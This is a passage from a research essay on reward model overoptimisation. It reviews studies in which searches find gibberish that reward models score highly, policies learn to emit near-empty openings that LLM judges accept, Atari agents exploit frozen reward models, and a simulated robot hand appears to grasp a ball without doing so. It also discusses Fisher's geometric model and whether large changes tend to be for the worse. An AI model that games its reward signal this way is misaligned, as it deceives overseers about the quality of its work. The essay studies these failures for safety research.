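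They also paired the model's ordinary stories, matching a more predictable one with a less predictable one. One of the less predictable stories scored 1 and another scored 2, but a third scored 4.5 and beat its partner on both quality and creativity. Across all eight pairs, the raters preferred the more predictable story in six.

The sample is small, with eight pairs and two raters, and four of the pairs were deliberately extreme. Still, if a reward model gave lower scores to the less predictable stories, its scores would usually have matched the raters' judgements. Improbable text is often worse, so a lower score for it is weak evidence that the model underestimates its value.

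### Unfamiliar text that scores too high

The best evidence for overestimation comes from text with ordinary wording and unfamiliar or wrong content. As described earlier, a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's writing greatly overrated biographies full of invented facts, which look just like true ones when the person is obscure. A process reward model was also too optimistic about attempts at hard competition problems. Nobody had selected these outputs for their scores either.

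Fein and colleagues found a similar weakness using questions with known answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer and compared it with a wrong answer stated plainly. The doubtful opening lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On school mathematics problems, one of the strongest models preferred the hesitant correct answer only 26.5% of the time. Because the correct answers are known, we can tell that the model overrates the confident wrong answer relative to the hesitant right one.

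Unfamiliar prompts can also make a reward model overrate a harmful answer relative to a safe one. One of the models tested by Mire and colleagues correctly scored a refusal higher when a question about a partner's iPhone PIN was in mainstream English. When the question and answers were in African American Language (AAL), it gave the higher score to the answer that gave the PIN as "1234".

A pessimism penalty that measured unfamiliarity only by wording would fall hardest on rare words and dialect, which reward models already tend to score lower, and would miss false statements written in fluent prose.

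Strange wording can also score too high. One Gemma model gave "sonder" 4.2 for "the greatest thing ever", which was among its highest scores and almost level with "Love". The writer John Koenig coined the word in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. In the 2025 vocabulary study, "sonder" also scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever, so at least one of those scores is probably too high.

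One of the Zephyr judges made a more blatant mistake when Nik Khah and Bahreini asked it which of two texts was more creative. It chose a story's words in scrambled order over the intact story 87% of the time, though it chose the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was better. They think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. Its base model had passed the same test under both wordings, so training had introduced the overestimate only for the question about creativity.

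Unusual length produces errors in both directions. Fein and colleagues used a language model to pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477, and compared both versions with a wrong solution of ordinary length. An older reward model chose the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer ones chose it less often, probably because they had been trained on data designed to remove a preference for long answers. Similarly, the labels on unfamiliar examples determined the direction of the error in the TriviaQA and MMLU experiments.

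For video, the errors found so far are mostly overestimates. In *RewardVerse*, a general model following written scoring instructions, with 15 examples per quality, gave scores that were too high on 15 of 16 qualities. Three other versions of the instructions also produced scores above the human ratings, by 0.55 to 1.10 points on a five-point scale. Most of the six existing video reward models in the same paper gave scores that either fell in a narrow range or were clearly shifted from the human ratings. Scores in a narrow range tend to be too high for bad videos and too low for good ones, as they would be if they drifted towards a constant. Unfamiliarity may not be the cause of either pattern.

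The RewardBench 2 prompt that asks for a colour of the rainbow would allow a direct test, because answers can differ in familiarity while being equally right or equally wrong. One could check whether "indigo" scores below "red", and whether a rare wrong answer such as "taupe" scores above a common one such as "brown". If reward models generally overestimate the unfamiliar, the rarer word should score higher in both pairs.

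## How reward models score outputs optimised against them

Reward models tend to give random gibberish a low score, but a search can find other gibberish that they score above a good answer. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested this on two Skywork reward models. One, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had ranked first on RewardBench 2. The other was built on Qwen3 8B. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers scored an answer by GPT-5, eight strings of random tokens (words and word fragments), and eight meaningless texts found by each of two automated searches for high scores.

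| Average score | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Gibberish from search A | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Gibberish from search B | +43.78 | +14.81 |

The Llama-based model scored all 800 texts from search B higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, but scored none of the random strings higher. For one prompt, a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, GPT-5's story scored 30.63, while a jumble of programming terms and scraps of several languages scored 43.75.

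Hardly anyone would prefer random or optimised gibberish to a real answer, so the true win rate is about zero for both. The random strings score 20.9 points below GPT-5's answers on average, which gives them a less than one in a billion chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. The optimised texts from search B score 26.3 points above GPT-5's answers, which gives odds of about 260 billion to one in their favour. The signed error in the win rate is therefore close to zero for random gibberish and close to 100 percentage points for optimised gibberish.

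This is strong evidence that unfamiliarity alone doesn't cause overestimation. Both kinds of text are far from anything in the comparison data, but the reward model overestimates only the kind that a search selected. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the failure isn't a simple effect of unfamiliar input.

Tests on unselected text can miss a reward model's largest overestimates. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^10,459 different strings of 2,048 tokens, so even a very large random sample gives almost no information about the highest scores among them. A reward model can underestimate nearly all unfamiliar text and still enormously overestimate some strings that a search could find.

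The high scores depended on the whole text. When the researchers cut the last eighth off the texts from search A, the Llama-based model's average score fell from above 30 to about 7. Kang and colleagues found a similar result on a smaller scale with handwritten digits. Most unfamiliar images moved a network's predictions towards a constant, but images designed to fool the network moved them away from that constant.

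Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this sort of gibberish. Zhang and colleagues ran their searches without a KL penalty and designed them to go beyond natural language. If the starting model gives each token of a 2,048-token text a probability of one in 1,000, a policy that always wrote that text would have a KL of about 14,000. With τ at 0.5, the penalty would be about 7,000 points, compared with a gain of 26. The gain would outweigh the penalty only if τ were below about 0.002.

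### Near-empty answers

Ordinary training did find a much simpler exploit in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The experiment trained a policy to solve reasoning problems and used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge whether each response was correct, given the question and the correct answer. During one run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only an opening, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the judge kept accepting these responses.

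The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten near-empty responses. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openings like the ones the policy had found. None contained an answer, so a judge overestimated any response it accepted.

When GPT-4o judged answers to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it accepted a lone colon as correct for 24.4% of the questions, a blank space for 35.9%, and "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 53.6%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted the colon for 90.8%. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may make this error less often.

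We can't use these rates to estimate how judges score odd answers in general. The researchers chose the ten responses because judges wrongly accept them, and since the true value is always zero, any error must be an overestimate. But we can compare the rates on easier and harder questions. GPT-4o accepted the colon for 24.4% of the school problems and only 1.0% of the AIME competition problems. Claude 4 did the reverse, at 15.0% of the school problems and 50.2% of the competition problems. If unfamiliar questions generally made judges accept more wrong answers, we would expect both models to have higher rates on the competition problems, which are presumably less familiar.

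Larger judges were not consistently better at rejecting near-empty responses. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, those with 7 and 14 billion judged normal answers well and wrongly accepted fairly few near-empty ones, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more. One possible reason is that a strong judge solves the problem itself and accepts the response because its own solution matches the correct answer. Removing the question from the judge's instructions cut the 72-billion model's average false acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on school problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of more open-ended questions.

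Zhao and colleagues also repaired the flaw by changing the training data. They had a language model write solutions to 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled these fragments incorrect. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples.

| 7-billion-parameter judge | Average false acceptance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
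| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no further training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained with the fragments added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The ordinary examples had already removed most of the problem. None of the ten test responses was among the added fragments, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. It also agreed with human verdicts on normal answers almost as well as the judge trained without the fragments (0.90 compared with 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

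As in the TriviaQA and MMLU experiments, the direction of the error depended on the training labels. The added fragments corrected a known overestimate without lowering the scores of all unusual outputs. The method's weakness is that someone has to know what kind of exploit to label.

A KL penalty might not have helped. Even if the starting model would have answered with the single word "Solution" once in a million tries, the penalty for always doing so would be 0.14 points with τ at 0.01, while an accepted answer scores a full point.

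### When scores rise and true reward falls

Gao and colleagues produced the best-known demonstration of this problem in 2022. They optimised answers against reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, using both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores. As optimisation went on, the reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

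They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL between the final policy and the starting one. The gold scores fitted two simple formulas:

best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

A reward of zero is the starting policy's average. α sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and β sets how strongly the improvement later reverses. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

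Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, and the reward model's own score rises by 1.2 points for each unit of d. (These values are invented, and Gao and colleagues found the reward model's scores harder to fit than the gold ones, although they did rise in a roughly straight line.) Best-of-N then gives:

| Answers per prompt, N | d | Reward model's score | Gold reward | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
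| about 150 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 | 2.85 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |

In this example, the reward model already overestimates the chosen answer at N = 6, while more search still improves the answers. At N = 24 million, the chosen answer is no better than one picked at random, but its score is higher than at any smaller N.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after looking at results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well in an experiment up to N = 60,000.

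They traced part of the overestimate to the ordinary effect of selection. That effect can't make true reward fall when errors are independent and normally distributed, so they attributed the fall mostly to answers moving outside the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length even beyond the point where it stops helping. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

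That explanation is plausible, but the curve alone doesn't establish it. Kwa and colleagues showed that true reward can fall if errors are heavy-tailed or depend on true value, even if unfamiliarity plays no part.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold scores of outputs optimised against them fell less steeply. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimisation. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was almost the same for both policies. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier.

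### How far to trust a gold model

A gold model can share the reward model's mistakes, and it can also make its own as the answers become stranger. If it gives low scores to unusual but good answers, part of the fall in gold reward doesn't reflect worse answers.

Gao and colleagues also pointed out that people's judgments can differ from what they want, so a gold model that reproduced those judgments perfectly might still score some outputs wrongly. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it. An experiment that treats a gold model's scores as the truth does not measure such errors.

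*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve with a different judge. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on human comparisons without building a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers with human-written ones, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning described the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. So the rise and fall isn't specific to one gold model. But the study doesn't measure overestimation directly, because it had no separate reward model whose scores could be compared with the win rates.

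### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the peak depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in 2026. In their theory, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the average improvement over the starting policy can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

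The part with K limits how much any policy can improve without moving further from the starting model. The part with M comes from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the best estimate of its value is the average. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of the 2pM responses, and the standard bound for the highest of N random draws, with N = 2pM, gives the limit.

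The ceiling rises very slowly with more data. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to select from up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. With the smallest reward models, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M accounted for 99.0%, so the results support slow growth much more strongly than they support the exact formula. The pattern also held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

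The theory predicts that the ceiling levels off once the KL exceeds what the data can support, whereas Gao and colleagues saw a fall. This difference arises because the theory allows for a reward model that makes the best possible use of its data. Such a model would assign the average score to every response its data gave no information about, so further search would bring no gain or loss.

When gold reward falls, the reward model must be giving some poor responses higher scores than its data justify, which is worse than lacking information. Averaging several networks could remove much of the problem if these scores came only from random variation between trained networks, but not if they came from something all such networks learn, like rewarding length.

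### Responses outside the training data

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) based their measure of unfamiliarity on the reward model's training data instead of on KL.

Their reward model has an extra output that predicts the next token of the text in its training data. They call a response "supported" if the predicted probability of every token, given the tokens before it, meets a threshold, which they set at one in 10,000.

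They then trained a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and compared its responses with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts. A gold model decided which response in each pair was better. Over three runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on the following shares of pairs:

| | Supported responses | Unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| Run 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
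| Run 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

The reward model did about as well on supported responses as on its ordinary test data. On unsupported responses it did only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the share of unsupported responses grew during training. This is good evidence for the first premise of the argument for pessimism, that errors grow as inputs become less familiar.

These accuracies don't show whether the reward model scored responses too high or too low, but its scores during training are more informative. They rose under every method that Dai and colleagues tried, but under most of the standard methods the gold model's scores did not rise as much. Under those methods, the reward model increasingly overestimated the policy's responses relative to the starting policy's.

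They also ran a version without a gold model, training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset and using GPT-4o to compare the policies' answers. After 79 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy won 50.8% of comparisons with the starting policy. After 158 steps it won 46.8%, although the reward model's average score had kept rising. The drop below 50% is small and could be chance, but even if the answers had only stayed as good as the starting policy's, the rising score would still be an overestimate.

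These results don't fully separate the effects of unfamiliarity from those of selection. Unsupported responses were most common late in training, when the policy had already adapted to the reward model's scores, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from that adaptation. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same stage of training would be a fairer test.

The researchers' proposed remedy, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), gives some evidence that unfamiliarity matters in its own right. BSPO changes the estimate of future reward that guides training. It gives tokens unsupported by the reward model's training data a value lower than any real response could earn. It leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged, provided the policy goes on to write only supported tokens. The policy therefore learns to write text that resembles the training data, but within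 those limits it still trains on the same scores.

With BSPO, the reward model's score and the gold reward rose together. In the experiment judged by GPT-4o, the BSPO policy won 61.5% of comparisons with the starting policy after 158 steps, and 63.1% against the policy from ordinary reinforcement learning. If selecting for high scores were enough to cause the overestimation, keeping the policy to familiar outputs should not have helped this much.

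BSPO also let the policy move further from its starting point without harm than a KL penalty could. One would expect this if harm comes from leaving the reward model's training data rather than from moving away from the starting model.

Some of the errors seem to have involved response length. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, responses grew almost to the maximum length the researchers allowed, but they stayed moderate in length under BSPO, even though the method doesn't limit length directly.

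Like other forms of pessimism, BSPO penalises unfamiliar responses even when they are good. The experiments don't show how many good responses the policy gave up, because they compare it only with policies trained by other methods.

### Games with a known score

In a video game, the true reward is the game's own score, so no language model or human judge has to supply it. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested reward models against this score in nine Atari games. The reward model was given the screen with the score blacked out and trained on up to 6,800 comparisons between clips less than two seconds long. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the real score, so human error can't explain the results of those experiments.

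Normally the reward model and the player learned together. As the player improved, the judge compared new clips of its play, and the reward model learned from those comparisons. The researchers then froze the best reward model for each game and trained a new player from scratch on its scores for 50 million steps.

Training a new player with a finished reward model did not significantly improve performance in any game, although a finished model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new player did much worse. As its training continued, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, because the player had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but the game did not.

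The predicted rewards have an arbitrary scale, so we can't say by how many game points the model was wrong. The direction of the error is still clear, because no change of units can turn a falling score into a rising one. A frozen reward model failed badly in three games out of nine, all chosen because they are hard to explore. In the other six, a player could train against the frozen model for 50 million steps without a comparable collapse.

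Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only after feedback stopped. When feedback continued, a player that found a loophole soon produced clips of itself using it, and the judge marked those clips down. The real score sometimes fell before recovering.

Leike and colleagues reproduced one of these curves in their proposal for reward modeling. They thought a better reward model could in principle fix every such loophole, but said the approach's greatest weakness was possibly the uncertainty over whether this would work in practice.

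### Why a new agent can fail

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in simpler settings where they had written the true reward. One was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. As in the Atari experiments, they trained one agent alongside the reward model, then froze the model and used it to train new agents.

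The researchers varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of feedback, without changing the number of comparisons. With more practice, the original agent ran better, but the new agents trained on the frozen reward model did worse.

With 8 million steps of practice in total, most of the comparison clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million they ranged from bad to good. The researchers suspect that the reward model from the 8-million-step run was trained on too little poor running to score it properly. A new agent starts out moving at random, so its early behaviour is the kind that reward model had the least data on.

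In this case, familiar behaviour is good and most unfamiliar behaviour is bad, as the third premise assumes. The reward model didn't learn this from the data, because hardly any of the comparisons contained bad behaviour.

A second experiment shows these errors in a small grid with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents learned to stay inside, so the comparisons rarely covered the outer room and did little to determine the network's predictions there. In some runs, the network predicted a higher reward for a square in the outer room than for any square in the inner one. A new agent that followed these predictions went to that square and earned almost nothing.

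With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the original ones, and almost as many did much worse. McKinney and colleagues then trained five reward models on different samples of the comparisons and averaged their predictions. Every new agent now did at least as well as the original agent from the same run.

The average contained no pessimism penalty. It worked because when one network overrated a square, the other four usually didn't overrate it as much, so averaging lowered the highest false peaks. This fits errors that vary from one network to the next better than a shared tendency to overestimate the outer room, which averaging would not have removed. However, the grid is tiny, and McKinney and colleagues warned that averaging might not work on a larger scale.

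### Errors that build on one another

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns entirely from recordings of past behaviour. It can't try an action to see whether the predicted reward is correct, so it has nothing like the continuing feedback that protected the Atari players.

Many of these agents also estimate long-term value in a way that lets overestimates accumulate. They estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted highest estimate at the next step. Picking the highest estimate tends to favour estimates that are too high, and those errors become part of the target for the previous step.

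Suppose each step offers ten equally good actions, and each estimate of an action's value has a fresh random error with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the action with the highest estimate adds an overestimate of 1.54 on average. If the agent weights each step's reward at 90% of the one before, the overestimates from all later steps add up to 0.9 × 1.54 / (1 − 0.9), or about 13.9.

In the robot-control recordings described earlier, the search for high predicted values led to actions close to the maximum size. These actions were rarer in the recordings, so their predicted values were based on the least data.

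## Whether large changes to the present state are usually for the worse

Nobody can sample outcomes such as cities on Mars, so the prior in the Bayesian correction for them has to come from a general view about large changes. The third premise of the argument for pessimism is one such view, that true value tends to fall as outcomes move away from the status quo.

### An environment that suits people

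Dearnaley argues that large changes to the present state are usually for the worse because people's surroundings are already extraordinarily good for them, compared with a random patch of the universe or a random arrangement of matter. Natural selection fitted people to life on this planet, and they then arranged the world to suit themselves.

He added that if people could have predicted that some other state would be good, and could have reached it, they would already have done so. This argument applies only to states people could foresee and reach. For example, nobody has had the means to build a city on Mars, so the absence of one is no evidence about whether people would like it.

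Shah replied that he really liked the idea and it had motivated his own research on inferring preferences from the state of the world. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which presents that research, gives an example in which Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

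Their algorithm considers many possible sets of preferences. For each set, it calculates how likely a person with those preferences would have been to leave the room as it is:

P(state | preferences) = sum of P(history | preferences) over all histories that end in that state

It then looks for the preferences that make the observed state most likely. Suppose a person who cares about the vase would leave it intact 99% of the time, and a person who doesn't care would do so 40% of the time. If the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Alice cares, seeing the intact vase raises that to 71%. The longer she has lived with the vase, the stronger the evidence, because someone who didn't care about it would have had more chances to break it.

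A carpet usually provides little evidence of whether people like walking on it, since it looks much the same either way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes an exception in which a carpet on a convenient route is pristine, so people must have been avoiding it on purpose.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms against two methods that penalise change. One penalised the robot for any departure from the room's starting state, and the other for making other states harder to reach. The robot avoided the vase under all three methods.

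The next room had a toy train running around a track. The robot that was penalized for any departure from the starting state immediately broke the train, because a moving train keeps leaving its starting position. In another room, the train would stop without a new battery. The algorithm inferred from the running train and a missing battery that Alice wanted the train to keep running, so its robot replaced the battery. Both other methods let the train stop when the instructions mentioned only the door.

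These rooms are toy examples, and the researchers chose the relevant features by hand. But the examples still show a weakness in a general presumption against change, because keeping a place in good order can require changing things.

The algorithm failed in one room, where the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Its survival was therefore no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. With either of the methods that penalise change, the robot left the vase intact. It also did so with the algorithm when Alice's starting position was unknown, because the algorithm then included histories in which she might have broken the vase. Shah and colleagues mention a more serious case, the oxygen in the atmosphere. People need it but didn't put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want to keep it. Dearnaley's broader presumption covers oxygen, because natural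 selection adapted people to the air they breathe.

A later version, in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), used a few snapshots of simulated robots to infer what they had been doing. It performed fairly well, but the paper concludes that the state of an environment can't completely replace other information about the reward.

### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher calculated how often a random change improves something that is already well adapted. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) describes his model, in which an organism is a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. Fitness is highest at one point and falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism some distance in a random direction.

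*Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (2016) gives the result for a large number of traits:

chance that the change helps = 1 − Φ(x), where x = r√n / (2d)

Here r is the size of the change, n is the number of traits, d is the distance to the optimum, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The formula follows from geometry. Part of any change points towards or away from the optimum, and the rest goes sideways, which increases the distance to the optimum. To make up for this increase, the part pointing towards the optimum must be longer than r²/(2d). For a change in a random direction, that part averages zero, with a standard deviation of r/√n. Dividing r²/(2d) by this standard deviation gives x.

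Suppose there are 100 traits, the optimum is 10 units away, and value is minus the squared distance from the optimum. Then:

| Size of change | x | Chance that it helps | Average effect on value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 46% | −0.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 16% | −4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2% | −16 |

Even the largest of these changes covers only 40% of the distance to the optimum. With 10,000 traits, a change would have to be ten times smaller to have the same chance of helping.

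If the optimum were 100 units away instead of 10, a change of size 4 would help 42% of the time. The chance of improvement never exceeds 50%, however bad the starting point. Dearnaley's minefield, where a random disturbance would probably help, is therefore impossible in Fisher's model.

The model supports Dearnaley's belief that an unfamiliar state is worse on average, but not his belief that the uncertainty has a long downside tail. For a change of size 4, the effects are spread almost symmetrically around a loss of 16 points, with a standard deviation of 8. His belief in a long tail has to rest on a separate judgment that some changes could be catastrophic.

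A low chance of success also matters less if one can undo the failures. Nichol and colleagues describe a similar point by the geneticist Motoo Kimura. Small mutations are more likely to be beneficial, but they bring smaller benefits and are more easily lost by chance, so mutations of intermediate size are the most likely to drive adaptation. In the example, someone who tries random changes and keeps only the improvements gains an average of 0.14 points per attempt with changes of size 0.2, 0.40 points with changes of size 1.2 (even though only 27% of them help), and 0.07 points with changes of size 4.

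### When the model's assumptions fail

Fisher's model assumes that every change can affect every trait, that there is a single best state, and that this best state does not change over time.

Many real changes affect only a few things. A new flavour of coffee, for example, has no effect on hospitals. Nichol and colleagues report that complexity slows adaptation less when mutations affect only some traits. Biologists now fit versions of the model with such limited effects to animal genomes, as in *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals*. *Adaptive mutation of biochemical reaction constants* (2007) examined a version in which mutations do not affect every trait. When no mutation was larger than the largest that could help, about 10% were beneficial, even with 10,000 dimensions. The paper describes this figure as unrealistically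 high and concludes that real mutations must often be larger.

There may also be several peaks, separated by worse states. Nichol and colleagues describe 15 sets of measurements of how combinations of mutations affect bacteria exposed to different drugs, and 14 of them had more than one peak. Another experiment studied five mutations in a gene for antibiotic resistance. Bacteria could acquire all five in 120 possible orders, but every step was beneficial in only 18 of them. From a low peak, a large change can lead to a better state even when every small change does harm.

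When conditions change, the optimum can also move, and leaving everything as it is can then make things worse too. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* compared flu viruses grown with and without the drug oseltamivir. The average beneficial mutation gave an advantage of 2.6% with the drug and 1.6% without it, as expected if the drug had moved the optimum further away. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* found that complex organisms adapt in larger steps than simple ones when the optimum moves, the opposite of the result for a fixed optimum.

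### How often real changes help

Beneficial mutations are rare. *The fundamental theorem of natural selection with mutations* quotes an older estimate by Gerrish and Lenski of a million harmful mutations for every beneficial one. The exact ratio is doubtful, because beneficial mutations with small effects are hard to detect and many disappear by chance.

Online experiments are a better guide than mutations to changes that people propose, because mutations have no purpose. In an A/B test, a company shows some users the current version of a product and others a changed version, then compares the results. Kohavi (2022) lists success rates for these tests in slides about *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022). The rate was 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search.

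Most of these changes failed even though people had thought them worth building and testing. The lower success rate at Bing is consistent with Fisher's model, in which changes help less often near the optimum. *Lessons from Ronny Kohavi*, a collection of remarks from a podcast, quotes him calling Bing "a much more optimized domain".

But a change that doesn't help isn't necessarily harmful. According to Dmitriev (2016), about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft made things better, a third made no detectable difference, and a third made things worse, so a change there was about as likely to help as to harm. The benefits can also be large. One change at Bing raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and nobody had appreciated its value before the test.

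These results don't transfer easily to changes like settling Mars. The tests measure things like revenue, many of the changes are as small as underlining links, and a company can withdraw a failed change.

Kohavi's slides also show how a low success rate should affect one's trust in good results. If 10% of changes are real improvements, and a test detects 80% of those but mistakes 2.5% of useless changes for improvements, then 22% of the changes that pass are false successes. The low success rate justifies some doubt, but passing one such test still raises a change's chance of being a real improvement from 10% to 78%.

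### Why has nobody done it already?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) consider a similar problem in medicine, asking when we can expect to improve a healthy human body. They note that even repairing a sick one is difficult, and cite a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900. They ask of any proposed enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?", and call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge. If nobody can answer it, the enhancement may have a hidden drawback.

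They accept three kinds of answer, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) illustrates them with updated examples. One is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, so a more active brain would have been hard to fuel when food was scarce. Many people today could meet the extra demand by eating more.

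Another possibility is that evolution couldn't produce the improvement. It had no way to make a titanium skeleton. It may also have been unable to get rid of the appendix, because shrinking it step by step would have made infection more likely. A surgeon can remove the whole appendix at once.

The remaining answer is that people want something different from what evolution favours. Contraception means people have fewer children, but many value the control it gives them.

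A good answer removes this reason for pessimism, though it doesn't prove that an enhancement will work. If there is no good answer, Bostrom and colleagues recommend great caution unless there is other evidence of safety, such as a long record of successful use. In their example, mice engineered to have better memories also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

Dearnaley argues that people would already have made a change if it were good. This reasoning fits turning all farmland into forest, which people know how to do but haven't done because they would starve. It doesn't apply to a city on Mars, because people haven't been able to build one. They might or might not be happy there.

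Some critics say the challenge assumes that evolution finds the best design. Bostrom and colleagues reply that its purpose is to identify where evolution falls short, and that overestimating evolution would only cause more false alarms. The reply is fair, but a false alarm can mean giving up a real improvement, and so can a pessimism penalty.

### Whose preferences shaped the world?

The present state may suit the people who shaped it more than it suits everyone else. A town full of wide roads is good evidence of what drivers wanted, but not of what pedestrians wanted. Shah and colleagues suggest treating an environment as the work of several people with different goals, but their experiments involve only one person, Alice.

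A situation can also persist without suiting anyone very well. Bostrom and colleagues use the example of peacocks, which grow enormous tails because peahens prefer them. The species would probably be better off if every male had a smaller tail, but a single male with a smaller tail would not find a mate. People can get stuck in similar situations, such as an arms race that all sides would prefer to end.

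These cases weaken the premise more for institutions and habits than for basic necessities. A change that threatened the supply of oxygen or food would be bad for almost everyone, regardless of who designed the society they live in.

Past reforms are another reason to doubt the premise. The abolition of slavery and votes for women were both large changes from what had been normal. An AI system that followed Dearnaley's presumption in 1800 would have counted the unfamiliarity of both reforms against them. Slave societies were far better for people than a random arrangement of matter, but that was no reason to think that ending slavery would make things worse.

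One can reply that we can't infer how often large changes succeed from a list of famous successes. The Soviet Union's forced collectivisation of farms was also a large, deliberate change, and it contributed to a famine that killed millions. Nobody has the complete list of large social changes needed to calculate a success rate. Even if most changes fail, the world can improve if people keep the good ones and reverse the bad ones.

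### Changes chosen by a capable planner

Fisher's formula applies to changes in random directions, but plans are not random. In the example with 100 traits, a random change of size 4 lowers the score by 16 points on average, while a change of the same size aimed straight at the optimum raises it by 64.

Real plans fall somewhere in between, because they have side effects that nobody intended. Suppose a plan moves the world 1 unit towards the optimum, and its side effects move it 2 units in unrelated directions. If we multiply the size of the whole plan by k, then

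gain = 20k − 5k²

The original plan gains 15 points. A plan twice as large gains 20, one four times as large gains nothing, and one five times as large loses 25. The benefit grows roughly in proportion to the plan's size, while the harm from side effects grows with its square.

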